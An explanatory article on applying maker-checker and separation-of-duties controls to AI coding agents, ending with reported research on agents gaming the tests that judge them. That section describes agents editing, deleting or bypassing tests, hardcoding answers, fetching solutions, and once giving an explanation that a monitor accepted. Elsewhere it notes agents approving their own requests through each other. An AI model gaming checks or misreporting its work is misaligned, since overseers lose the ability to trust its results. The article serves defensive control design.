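# Maker-checker and separation of duties for AI agents

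## What maker-checker and separation of duties mean

Maker-checker is a rule that whoever prepares a sensitive action may not also approve it. Banks routinely apply it to payments. It is part of a wider practice that accountants call separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it alone. Both ideas were developed for human employees, and organisations now have to decide how to apply them to software that writes code and prepares payments on people's behalf.

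In a £48,000 payment to a supplier, an accounts clerk might be the maker, the party that prepares the action. The clerk enters the supplier's bank details, the amount and the invoice number, and the banking system stores the entry as pending without sending any money. A colleague is the checker, the party that examines the maker's work and can refuse it. The colleague compares the entry with the invoice and the original order, then approves it or sends it back. The system releases the money if the approval comes from the colleague's login, but rejects an approval from the clerk's own. At the end of the month, someone who took part in neither step compares the bank statement with the company's books.

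A code change by an AI agent passes through similar stages. An agent is software that uses a language model and tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands or preparing payments. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to correct a rounding mistake in a company's invoicing program. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs the test suite, a set of automated checks. One test might enter an order for three items at £9.99 each and fail unless the total is £29.97. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody reviews before it joins the main code. A reviewer approves it, and a deployment system installs the new version for customers to use.

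In the payment example, the bank's checker consults an invoice that came from the supplier and that the clerk could not rewrite. Tests, by contrast, usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too. The checker may then be relying on evidence supplied by the maker. In documented cases, agents have altered the tests instead of fixing the code.

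It can also be unclear who the checker is. If the engineer who instructed an agent also approves its pull request, the record shows two names. It is better to count parties than names. A party is a single source of decisions, which can be a person, an agent, or a person together with the agents that person directs. The engineer and the agent are therefore one party. The engineer's review is still useful because it may catch the agent's mistakes, but nobody has checked the engineer's own decisions.

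### Three rules that people confuse

Banks often use "maker-checker" and "four eyes" as synonyms. The difference matters little when two honest clerks handle a single payment, but it matters more to someone designing a workflow.

The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to see and agree to an action before it takes effect. Their roles can be identical, as when two directors sign a cheque or two missile officers turn keys in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The principle does not restrict who draws up the cheque. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a version called dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, under which a command runs only after two authorised individuals approve it. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay where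 public safety depends on an immediate response. US Air Force policy on nuclear weapons also requires each person to know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other, a condition that other users of the rule tend to leave unstated.

Maker-checker requires one person to prepare a transaction and another to authorise it. The rule applies to each transaction separately, so Anna can enter a payment that Ben approves, and Ben can later enter one that Anna approves.

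Separation of duties concerns the standing powers people hold across a whole process. Suppose Ben, who approves payments, also administers the company's user accounts. He creates a login for an employee who does not exist, enters a payment under that name and approves it under his own. The payment passes the software's maker-checker test because the two logins differ. The fault is that Ben holds conflicting duties, which are duties that together let one party cause an error or fraud and also hide it or let it through.

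Agents make Ben's trick easy to perform by accident. An engineer who is short of time starts another agent under a different account and has it approve the first agent's pull request. The code platform allows the change because two accounts were involved. This doesn't meet the four-eyes principle, which requires two people. Maker-checker appears satisfied in the log, but one person started both agents and could have steered either.

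### The four duties of accounting

Accountants divide the work around any asset into four duties. Authorisation is approving a transaction. Custody is control of the asset, whether cash, stock or the power to move money out of an account. Record-keeping is making the entries that show what happened. Reconciliation is comparing those entries with outside evidence, such as a bank statement or a warehouse count. Ideally, nobody holds more than one of these duties.

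Accountants refuse to combine certain pairs of duties because one duty would let a person steal and the other would let them hide it. Someone who opens the post and also approves bad-debt write-offs can pocket a customer's cheque, then write off the debt so that the books balance. Someone who deposits cash and also reconciles the bank statement can keep some of the cash and report that the figures agree. Someone who approves time sheets and also hands out wages can approve hours for a worker who does not exist and keep the pay. More generally, two duties should be separated if a person holding both could, in the ordinary course of work, commit an irregularity and conceal it.

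A firm with three employees cannot give every duty to a different person. Accountants then use compensating controls, which reduce the risk without removing the conflict, such as a supervisor's review, a log that the person doing the work cannot edit, or a report of every unusual transaction. Auditors treat these weaker controls as second best, but they are often what a small organisation can afford.

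The collapse of the London merchant bank Barings in February 1995 is the standard example of what happens when one person holds conflicting duties. Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the bank's futures subsidiary in Singapore. He also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades, according to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). His job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which his superiors regarded as nearly riskless. Instead, he made large unauthorised bets, and his control of the back office allowed him to alter the number and details of his transactions and put the losses in secret accounts, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

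The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. After the collapse it was £827 million, or £927 million including the cost of closing out the positions, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors had recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but management did not do it. On these figures, if someone else had taken over the back office that autumn, the loss at that point would still have been smaller than the bank's capital.

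Splitting Leeson's job might not have saved Barings on its own, because London also failed at reconciliation. Hansard records that London sent the money that funded the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trading positions. The official inquiry also found confusion in management, and clear segregation of duties was one of its five lessons for managers. The outside auditor in Singapore had judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory while Leeson held both jobs, so an organisation can evidently pass an audit without separating these duties.

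### Catching mistakes and deterring fraud

The control has two purposes. A second person may notice an honest mistake that the first overlooked, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice to complete a theft. In a bank, the same procedure serves both purposes, so there is little reason to distinguish them. The distinction matters for agents because the two purposes depend on different things.

A checker catches fewer mistakes when they tend to make the same ones as the maker. Suppose that clerks get 2 payments in 100 wrong and that checkers miss 1 wrong payment in 10. Then 0.2% of payments go out wrong, compared with 2% if there were no check. Now suppose that half of the clerks' mistakes come from a badly designed form that misleads the checkers in the same way. The checkers miss all of that half and a tenth of the rest, or 55% of the mistakes, so 1.1% of payments go out wrong. The company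 still pays for two people, but the checkers catch only half as many mistakes as in the first case.

A shared error is a mistake that the maker and checker both make for the same reason, so the check misses it. Two agents running on the same language model probably have more in common than two clerks using the same form, so they may share more errors. The checker still doesn't have to be human to catch mistakes, as long as it can notice what the maker missed.

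Deterrence depends on how risky it is to find an accomplice. A clerk who wants to steal has to approach a colleague, who may refuse or report the approach, and both risk dismissal and prison. These risks don't obviously apply to agents. A person who directs both the making agent and the checking agent needs no accomplice, because they can instruct each one themselves. Two agents can also go wrong together without colluding, for example when both read a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

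Fear of punishment can still deter the people who direct agents, provided that records tie each agent to a person. Controlling the agents themselves requires limiting what they can do. An agent whose account lacks permission to release a payment cannot release it, whether the attempt comes from a bug, a hidden instruction or a dishonest user. A design that gives both agents full permissions and relies on the checking agent to disapprove of misconduct lacks the restriction that would stop a fraud.

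### From two keys to access control

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers, including separation of privilege, which they credited to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or individuals, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle therefore covers mistakes as well as fraud, and programs as well as people. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and said that a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

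The four-eyes principle is similar to a lock that needs two keys. The accountants' version, which divides duties among different people, came into computer security in 1987 through David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military security had concentrated on who may read a secret, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about whether anyone can corrupt their records. In their model, users can change important data only through approved procedures, such as one that posts a payment and adjusts both accounts together. Someone must first certify that each procedure keeps the books consistent, and that person may not execute it. Otherwise, they could certify a procedure with a convenient flaw and then exploit the flaw.

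A workshop met in Massachusetts that October to discuss the paper, with the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, among the sponsors, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The rule applies fairly directly to an agent's code change. The test suite and the deployment script are procedures through which changes reach customers, so whoever judges those procedures sound should not also send their own changes through them.

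The current edition of SP 800-53 lists separation of duties as control AC-5, separately from dual authorization. NIST asks an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access permissions that support the separation. A written policy therefore meets only half of the control. NIST also wants the staff who administer access not to administer the audit function, which limits what someone in Ben's position could hide. It warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an agent might have no right to approve anything on the code platform but hold a password for the deployment system, and someone who reviewed either system alone would find nothing wrong.

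Earlier versions of the guidance were more specific about software. Tenable's *Separation of Duties* reproduces earlier wording that lists programming and "quality assurance and testing" among the functions that different individuals should perform, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* shows the same examples in a related NIST standard. The current AC-5 omits them, but the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state policy that cites the current edition, still lists development and testing as separate functions. So it is well established that the people who write a program should not be the only people who test it. These lists describe staff functions, however, and it would be a stretch to read them as forbidding programmers to write any tests for their own code.

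AC-5 refers to individuals and does not mention AI agents. The closest NIST wording is in the neighbouring control on access enforcement, which describes the active entities in a system as users or "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent fits the second description well. On that reading, an agent that approves its own user's work exercises that user's authority a second time, and no other individual has taken part. This supports counting parties instead of accounts, although it is an inference from a text written for other purposes, and it leaves open which duties only people may hold. AC-5 also has no standard list of duties to separate and leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in.

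## Listing the duties in an agent workflow and deciding which ones conflict

The designer of an agent workflow fills the blank that NIST leaves in AC-5 by listing the duties, finding the pairs that no single party should hold, and counting how many separate parties hold them. Agents make the counting harder because one person can appear in the records under several names.

### The duties in a software change

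A correction to a company's invoicing program involves at least ten duties:

- Writing the specification, which states what the program should do, such as rounding each total to the nearest penny.
- Writing the code.
- Writing the tests.
- Running the tests and reporting the result.
- Reviewing the change, which means reading it and commenting on it.
- Approving the change, which means allowing it into the main code.
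- Deploying the new version to customers.
- Holding the credentials, such as the password that lets a program install new versions.
- Keeping the log of who did what.
- Changing the rules of the checks, such as how many approvals a change needs or which tests it must pass.

Reviewing and approving are separate duties because an agent can comment on a change without having the authority to approve it. Running the tests is separate from writing them because an agent may run tests for its own use, but the official result should come from a machine it cannot alter.

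The last duty, changing the rules, is easy to overlook because most teams do it only a few times a year. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a design for company systems in which the agents that suggest actions cannot rewrite their own rules. A policy engineer drafts the rules, two other people sign them, and the system stores them where the agents have no write access.

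The list should record what each account can do, whatever its role is called. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it run shell commands, which can also change files. An agent in planning mode could therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes as one in building mode. A designer who listed the agent as a planner would have missed that it can also write code.

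### Which pairs conflict

Ten duties make 45 pairs. For each pair, the designer asks whether one party holding both duties could cause a fault and also let it through or hide it. Many pairs are harmless to combine. The table lists the answers for the pairs that matter most in a code change.

| Duties held together | What one party could do | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code and approving | Let its own faulty change into the main code | Yes |
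| Writing code and reviewing | Overlook its own mistake and report no problem | Yes, if the approver relies on the review |
| Writing code and writing tests | Write tests that faulty code passes | Yes, unless another party supplies or examines some of the tests |
| Writing code and running tests | Report a pass that never happened | Yes, for the run that the approver relies on |
| Writing the specification and writing code | Describe a fault as intended behaviour | Yes, unless the approver also checks the specification |
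| Writing code and holding deployment credentials | Install a version that nobody approved | Yes |
| Writing code or approving, and changing the rules | Switch off a check, pass the change and switch the check back on | Yes |
| Writing code, approving or deploying, and keeping the log | Remove the evidence afterwards | Yes |
| Reviewing and approving | Approve a change that another party wrote | No |
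| Approving and deploying | Release a change that another party wrote | No, if it cannot alter the version it releases |

Whether two duties conflict sometimes depends on the organisation's other controls. An agent can write both code and tests without much danger if somebody else adds tests it cannot change. Approving and deploying are compatible only if the deployment system rejects unapproved versions. Otherwise, whoever deploys can replace the approved version with another.

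*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for running agents at Amazon that includes several of these splits. The general rule is that a party that can author an effect may not also authorise it. For instance, an agent may edit a program's build instructions, but only a person can approve them. In one arrangement, a builder agent can write and compile a program but cannot run the result, while a runner agent can run it but cannot change it. Compiling a program can itself run code, so the builder still needs its own confinement.

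The system also separates two duties that an accountant might not think to separate, reading private data and sending data out. One agent can read a project's private files but has no network access. A second agent can search the web but cannot see the files, and the two exchange messages. Neither can leak the files alone, although the first could still put private data in a message to the second. A designer worried about leaks as well as faulty code should add these two duties to the list.

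### Counting the parties

A maker and a checker with different names are still one party if the same person can control both, whether by instructing them, using their accounts or changing their settings.

Suppose Priya, an engineer, wrongly believes that an invoicing program should round tax up on every line. She tells an agent to make the change, reads the result and approves it. Her review won't catch the misunderstanding, because the code does what she asked for. She could deliberately overcharge customers in the same way. Priya and the agent are one party because every decision was hers or followed from her instructions.

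SLSA's *Source*, the part of a software security standard that deals with code changes, leads to a similar count. At its highest level, two trusted humans must agree to each change to a protected branch, such as the main code. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If Priya uploads the agent's work as her own, another person must review it. If the agent uploads it under its own account, two people must review it, and Priya can be one of them.

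The SLSA standard's list of threats includes one person proposing a change from one account and approving it from another, which SLSA counters by matching every account to a unique person. The list also includes a reviewer who controls a bot. To address this, SLSA tells software producers to track everyone who can both review changes and control a privileged bot. Two common solutions it gives are barring bots from contributing or reviewing and requiring more human reviews.

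Two agents that share an account may also be one party. The system grants permissions to the account, so each agent can do whatever the other can, and nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. An attacker who takes over one gains the powers of both. But this depends on what the account allows. Two agents that share an account for reading code can still be separate parties if each needs its own credentials to change or approve anything, and different people control them.

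Separate accounts alone do not keep duties separate. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other, which people cannot do.

Chen and colleagues propose measuring the difference by finding, for each outcome, the smallest group of participants that can bring it about. In a bank where a case handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, the smallest group that can make a payment has two members. If the bank adds a second case handler who can pay directly, the smallest group shrinks to one. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main assistant can start helper agents that inherit its permissions. Each helper can do alone whatever the main assistant can, so starting ten of them adds no check.

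Requiring a reviewer adds a participant. In the most permissive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, turning on a reviewing model raised the average size of the smallest group from about one to about two. But Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as separate, even if it is dependent or careless. If Priya can rewrite the reviewing model's instructions, there is still only one party.

An agent could count as a separate party if nobody who directs the maker can change the agent's instructions, settings or account. SLSA's definition of a "trusted robot" similarly requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows instructions from whoever is typing would not qualify. An agent that did qualify might still miss the maker's mistakes if both ran on the same model.

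### The number of parties a task needs

Access-control researchers have a formal version of this rule. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, start with a task that needs permissions p₁ to pₙ and choose a number k, the fewest users who should be able to complete it. The system is safe if no group of k − 1 users holds all the permissions between them. With parties in place of users, the condition is:

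$$\text{for every group } G \text{ of } k-1 \text{ parties:}\quad \bigcup_{u \in G} \mathrm{perm}(u) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$$

Here perm(u) is the set of permissions that party u holds, and the union is the set of permissions the group holds together. The value of k must be at least 2 and at most n. Maker-checker is the case where k is 2, so the designer only has to confirm that no single party holds all the permissions. When k is 3, the designer has to check every pair of parties, or 15 pairs in a workflow with six parties. The general check becomes very hard to compute as k grows, but few workflows need a large k.

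Li and colleagues apply the formula to a purchase with four steps: ordering goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. They require at least three people to carry out the four steps, and they bar anyone from both ordering goods and authorising payment for them.

In their example, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and match invoices. This satisfies the second rule, since Alice cannot order and Bob cannot pay, but fails the first because together they hold all four permissions. If a third employee, Carl, takes over confirming deliveries from Alice, any two of them together lack at least one permission, so both rules hold.

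### Fixed roles or a rule for each transaction

An organisation can enforce such rules in two ways. Static separation never gives one person both permissions, so someone who can pay for orders can never place one. Dynamic separation lets people hold both permissions but stops them using both on the same transaction. The system keeps a history of each purchase and refuses a payment from whoever placed the order.

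Static separation is easier to audit because an auditor can read the permissions without looking at transactions. It is also more rigid and can fail when people change jobs. Suppose Bob places an order, loses the ordering permission and then gains the payment permission. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest removing open transactions that involve a permission before revoking it, or keeping a history for those transactions.

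Buyers of access-control software should check what "dynamic" means, because in one common standard it describes a control that only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. The user can still order goods, log out, log in under the other role and pay for them. This weakness matters more with agents, since many start a new session for every task. The history should therefore record both the session and the person directing the agent.

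The list of duties should also follow a transaction from one system to another. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a company with sales, accounting, procurement and personnel agents on four platforms. No agent held conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. Yet in 87 cases the chain of agents paid a sales commission larger than the margin on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which advises on such problems, and they do not name the company. They recommend giving each transaction an identifier shared across systems and testing for conflicts along the whole chain. It also seems that nobody at the company had the duty of comparing commissions with margins before payment.

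### A supplier payment

In the repaired purchase process, Bob orders goods and matches invoices, Carl confirms deliveries and Alice pays. The company now gives Bob's work to two agents and asks Alice to supervise them. The process then has four names in it: an ordering agent, an invoice agent, Carl and Alice.

Alice can instruct both agents, so she and the agents are one party with three of the four permissions. That party can order goods and pay for them, which breaks the second rule. Alice and Carl together hold all four permissions, which breaks the first. Alice could tell the ordering agent to buy from a friend's firm at twice the usual price. The invoice would match the order, Carl would truthfully confirm the delivery, and Alice would pay.

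To fix this, the company has Bob supervise the agents and removes Alice's access to their instructions and accounts. Bob's party then orders goods and matches invoices, Carl confirms deliveries, and Alice pays. The company keeps both agents and again needs three parties to complete a purchase.

### A code change

Priya's team wants at least two parties behind every change that reaches customers. Its first allocation falls short, although it splits the work among a coding agent, a reviewing agent and an automatic deployment system. The right-hand column shows a corrected allocation that involves Tom, an engineer who instructs neither agent.

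| Duty | Allocation that fails | Repaired allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Priya | Priya |
| Writing code | Coding agent, instructed by Priya | Coding agent, instructed by Priya |
| Writing tests | Coding agent | Coding agent, with Tom examining the tests |
| Running tests | Coding agent | Build server that the agent cannot alter |
| Reviewing | Reviewing agent, started by Priya | Tom, with the reviewing agent's comments as advice |
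| Approving | Reviewing agent | Tom |
| Deploying | Deployment system, after any approval | Deployment system, only after Tom's approval |
| Holding credentials | Coding agent's account | Deployment system, with two administrators needed to replace them |
| Keeping the log | Coding agent's account can edit it | Security team |
| Changing the rules | Coding agent, through a settings file | Two administrators acting together |

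In the first allocation, Priya instructs both agents, and the deployment system installs whatever the reviewing agent approves. Priya alone can therefore release a fault to customers. The coding agent could also do so without her knowledge, by editing the settings file to remove the approval requirement or by using the credentials directly.

After the repair, a faulty change could get through only if Priya and Tom both accepted it or two administrators misused their powers together. Priya and Tom can swap roles on the next change, so dynamic separation suits their duties, provided that Priya has not instructed the agent whose work she approves. The administrators' powers and the log need static separation, because someone who could alter either could affect every transaction at once. The security team keeps the log so that the administrators cannot edit it, as NIST advises.

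### What a small team can do instead

The repaired allocation needs at least five people. A team of two can still keep the most important part by having each person approve the other's changes. Both will probably have administrator rights, so either could switch off the approval rule. They can reduce that risk by sending the log to an outside service where neither can delete entries. The code platform can also alert both of them whenever the rules change, which doesn't prevent misuse but makes it harder to hide.

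Someone working alone has no second party, however many agents they run. They can still have a reviewing agent look for mistakes, keep credentials away from the coding agent, release changes to a few customers first, and pay an outsider to inspect a sample each month. Only the outsider's inspection adds another person's judgement, and it happens after the release.

SLSA accommodates such teams. Its second level, meant for organisations of any size, requires a permanent history of changes with evidence of who made them. The third adds technical controls that the code platform enforces, and only the fourth requires review by two people. SLSA (2025) also suggests that reviews focus on properties that matter for security, so that reviewers do not spend time on details such as variable names.

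### The cost of separating too much

Each extra separation takes somebody's time. If agents produce 30 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, requiring one approval per change takes seven and a half hours a day, and requiring a second doubles that. Li and colleagues warn that requiring a different person for each of the four purchasing steps may be too restrictive, and they allow one person to both order the goods and record the invoice.

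Strict controls also block legitimate work. Jing tested a system that puts a policy gate, a separate executor and an auditor between an agent and the computer. It sharply reduced successful attacks but wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The test set contained only 54 normal operations, and many of the refusals may come from the gate's particular rules, so the figure is a poor guide to how often separation would block legitimate work elsewhere. The result still suggests that designers should count wrongly blocked tasks as well as the faults their controls stop.

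A workflow can reduce the overhead of review by reserving the second party for actions that are hard to reverse. In the Amazon system, agents can act without review if the system can undo the action or has limited its reach in advance. A reviewing model discusses other actions with the agent that proposed them, and a person decides if the two can't agree on a safer way to do the work. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra safeguard and rely on restricted permissions to limit what agents can do.

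At the invoicing company, a spelling correction on a help page could go out after automatic tests alone, since anyone can reverse it in a minute. A change to how the program calculates tax could send thousands of wrong bills before anybody notices, so Tom's time is better spent on that change.

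## What agents do when they can change the tests that judge them

In the repaired allocation for the invoicing program, Tom examines the tests because the coding agent wrote them. A team that skips this step trusts the agent not to make the tests fit its code. Researchers have found that agents do this in anywhere from under 1% to over 90% of tasks, depending on the model, its instructions and whether an honest solution can pass.

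### Why a passing test becomes the goal

Software that searches for a passing result was finding shortcuts before language models existed. GenProg, an early automatic program-repair system, once had to sort a list. The check confirmed only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced code that returned an empty list. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes this as perhaps the first recorded case of reward hacking in programming. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

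Training coding agents creates a similar incentive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make rewarded actions more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team builds such tasks. The team takes a pull request that fixed a real bug, separates the fix from the accompanying tests, and restores the buggy code. The model tries to fix the bug, a script runs the tests, and the reward depends on whether they pass. The team confirms that each script fails on the buggy code and passes on the original fix, but the model could write many other programs, and some incorrect ones will also pass.

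Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated how often tests reward wrong code. The study used recorded coding attempts that had passed their tests and were then used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the reference fixes, excluding any that were identical to the reference. In 169 cases, the two programs gave different answers on something the task description covered. A language model reviewed those cases and judged 60 of the attempts wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. Adding a second model's verdicts gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked either model's verdicts. One of the wrong fixes contained a special case for the exact input the test used, and SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained to imitate it.

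An agent at work is under similar pressure. Its user often asks it to make the tests pass, and it runs them after each edit and tries again after every failure. It can end this loop just as well by weakening a test as by fixing the program.

### The ways to get a false pass

Test tampering means changing, deleting, skipping or bypassing tests so that faulty code appears to pass. Wang and colleagues sort this and related behaviour into seven classes. They had an automated reviewer read the commands and file edits in training attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models. Overall, 60.0% of the attempts passed their tests.

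| Class | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the tests | Edits a test, marks it to be skipped, or alters the answer it requires | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the test runner | Alters the program or settings that control how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Writing for the visible tests | Produces code that works for the known cases only | 30.0% | 51.6% |
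| Writing for the grader | Chooses what to submit by reasoning about how the grading works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Mining the project's history | Looks for the fix in stored versions of the code | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up the fix | Searches outside sources for information about the solution | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fetching the solution | Obtains the finished fix and may copy it | 4.3% | 72.3% |

In the invoicing program, code written only to pass the visible tests might return £29.97 whenever an order contains three items at £9.99, but get other totals wrong. The test file would be untouched, so a reviewer who only checked for edits to the tests would miss the problem. Edits to the tests or the test runner are easier to spot because they appear in the list of changed files.

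These shares probably overstate cheating. The reviewer flagged behaviour that could provide a shortcut, and programmers also read a project's history or adjust its test settings for good reasons.

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to earlier precautions, such as removing later versions of the code from the project's history. Agents may also tamper mostly when they are already failing, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. However, attempts that fetched the finished solution had a pass rate 12 points above average.

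The team then added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for known shortcuts, mainly ways of finding the published fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. They tested the resulting model on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source projects. The share of attempts that passed with the help of a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. In the run without the monitor, passes without a shortcut fell sharply late in training, but the overall pass rate stayed high and so did not reveal the decline.

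The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the same monitor both penalised the shortcuts and counted them. A model that had learned a shortcut the monitor did not detect would have looked honest. The team tried to limit this by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Cheating is hard to count because an honest pass and a dishonest one produce the same test result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by giving agents tasks that no honest solution could pass. It includes two impossible versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

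The first version changed one required answer. For example, if the description implied that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. The other version kept the correct test and added a contradictory one beside it. The main instructions told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so an agent could pass only by breaking those instructions.

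OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, where OpenAI's o3 passed 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Models cheated much less on the contest problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is now less useful than the effects of different working conditions.

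The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated on the contest problems. Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on these problems, all of which prohibited changes to the tests. The two loosest included little else except a request for a working function, and under them GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory tasks. The strictest also required the agent to stop when it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around the tests. Under these instructions, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. But on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to ordinary software work, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

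Giving agents a formal way to stop worked better for the OpenAI models. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that called for human help. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The original instructions had already told agents to stop, but the surrounding software kept returning failed submissions for more work. Some of the cheating therefore seems to come from a workflow that ends only when the tests pass. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

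When Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, so making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of these, such as writing code for particular tests or changing how the program compared values, remain possible when the tests are read-only. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to learn what the code should do.

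Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of completed tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the contest problems. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to replace outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to pass the altered test and described it as backward compatibility (support for older users of the program). The monitoring model accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse, and a human reviewer reading the same explanation would have the same difficulty.

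### Problems that an agent can solve honestly

Most tasks at work can be solved honestly, and the tasks in EvilGenie are closer to that situation. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with the test cases and the program that ran them in a folder the agents could edit. They removed up to 30% of the cases for each problem, with a maximum of ten, to use as held-out tests, which the agent writing the code can neither see nor change.

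Nine problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some answers that the problem statement allowed. The table gives the results on the other 145 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
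| Answers written in for particular tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Partial method that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Changed a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear cheating was rare here but much more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex hardcoded answers to particular tests on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern agrees with ImpossibleBench's finding that agents cheat more when the tests reject honest work.

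Claude Code's partial methods are harder to classify. A program might search small cases properly but return zero for every large one because zero is usually right. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but don't count it as reward hacking, since it might be the agent's best effort. Reviewers should still look for such code, because it can cause errors such as a customer receiving a wrong invoice.

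EvilGenie also compared three ways of detecting cheating. Watching for changes to the test files was the least informative. Only Gemini CLI edited or deleted them, and its solutions in those cases were correct. It usually deleted the test program after passing, apparently because it was trained to clean up its own files. The method missed the cases where Codex and Claude Code hardcoded answers to particular tests, because neither had touched the test files.

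Held-out tests caught more, but someone had to interpret the results. Across all 154 problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test and failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacking, three were partial methods, and four were honest mistakes such as slow code or a missed special case. Three other partial methods, all from Claude Code, passed even the held-out tests because the benchmark's cases didn't cover the inputs where those methods failed.

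Language models that read the finished code did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the sample contained only 12 genuine cases, and people did not read every solution the detection methods had passed. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues suggest they are easier to judge than changes to a large program. This fits the much lower detection rates Zhong and colleagues found on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench figures are probably the better guide for a company reviewing changes to its own software, although newer judges may do better.

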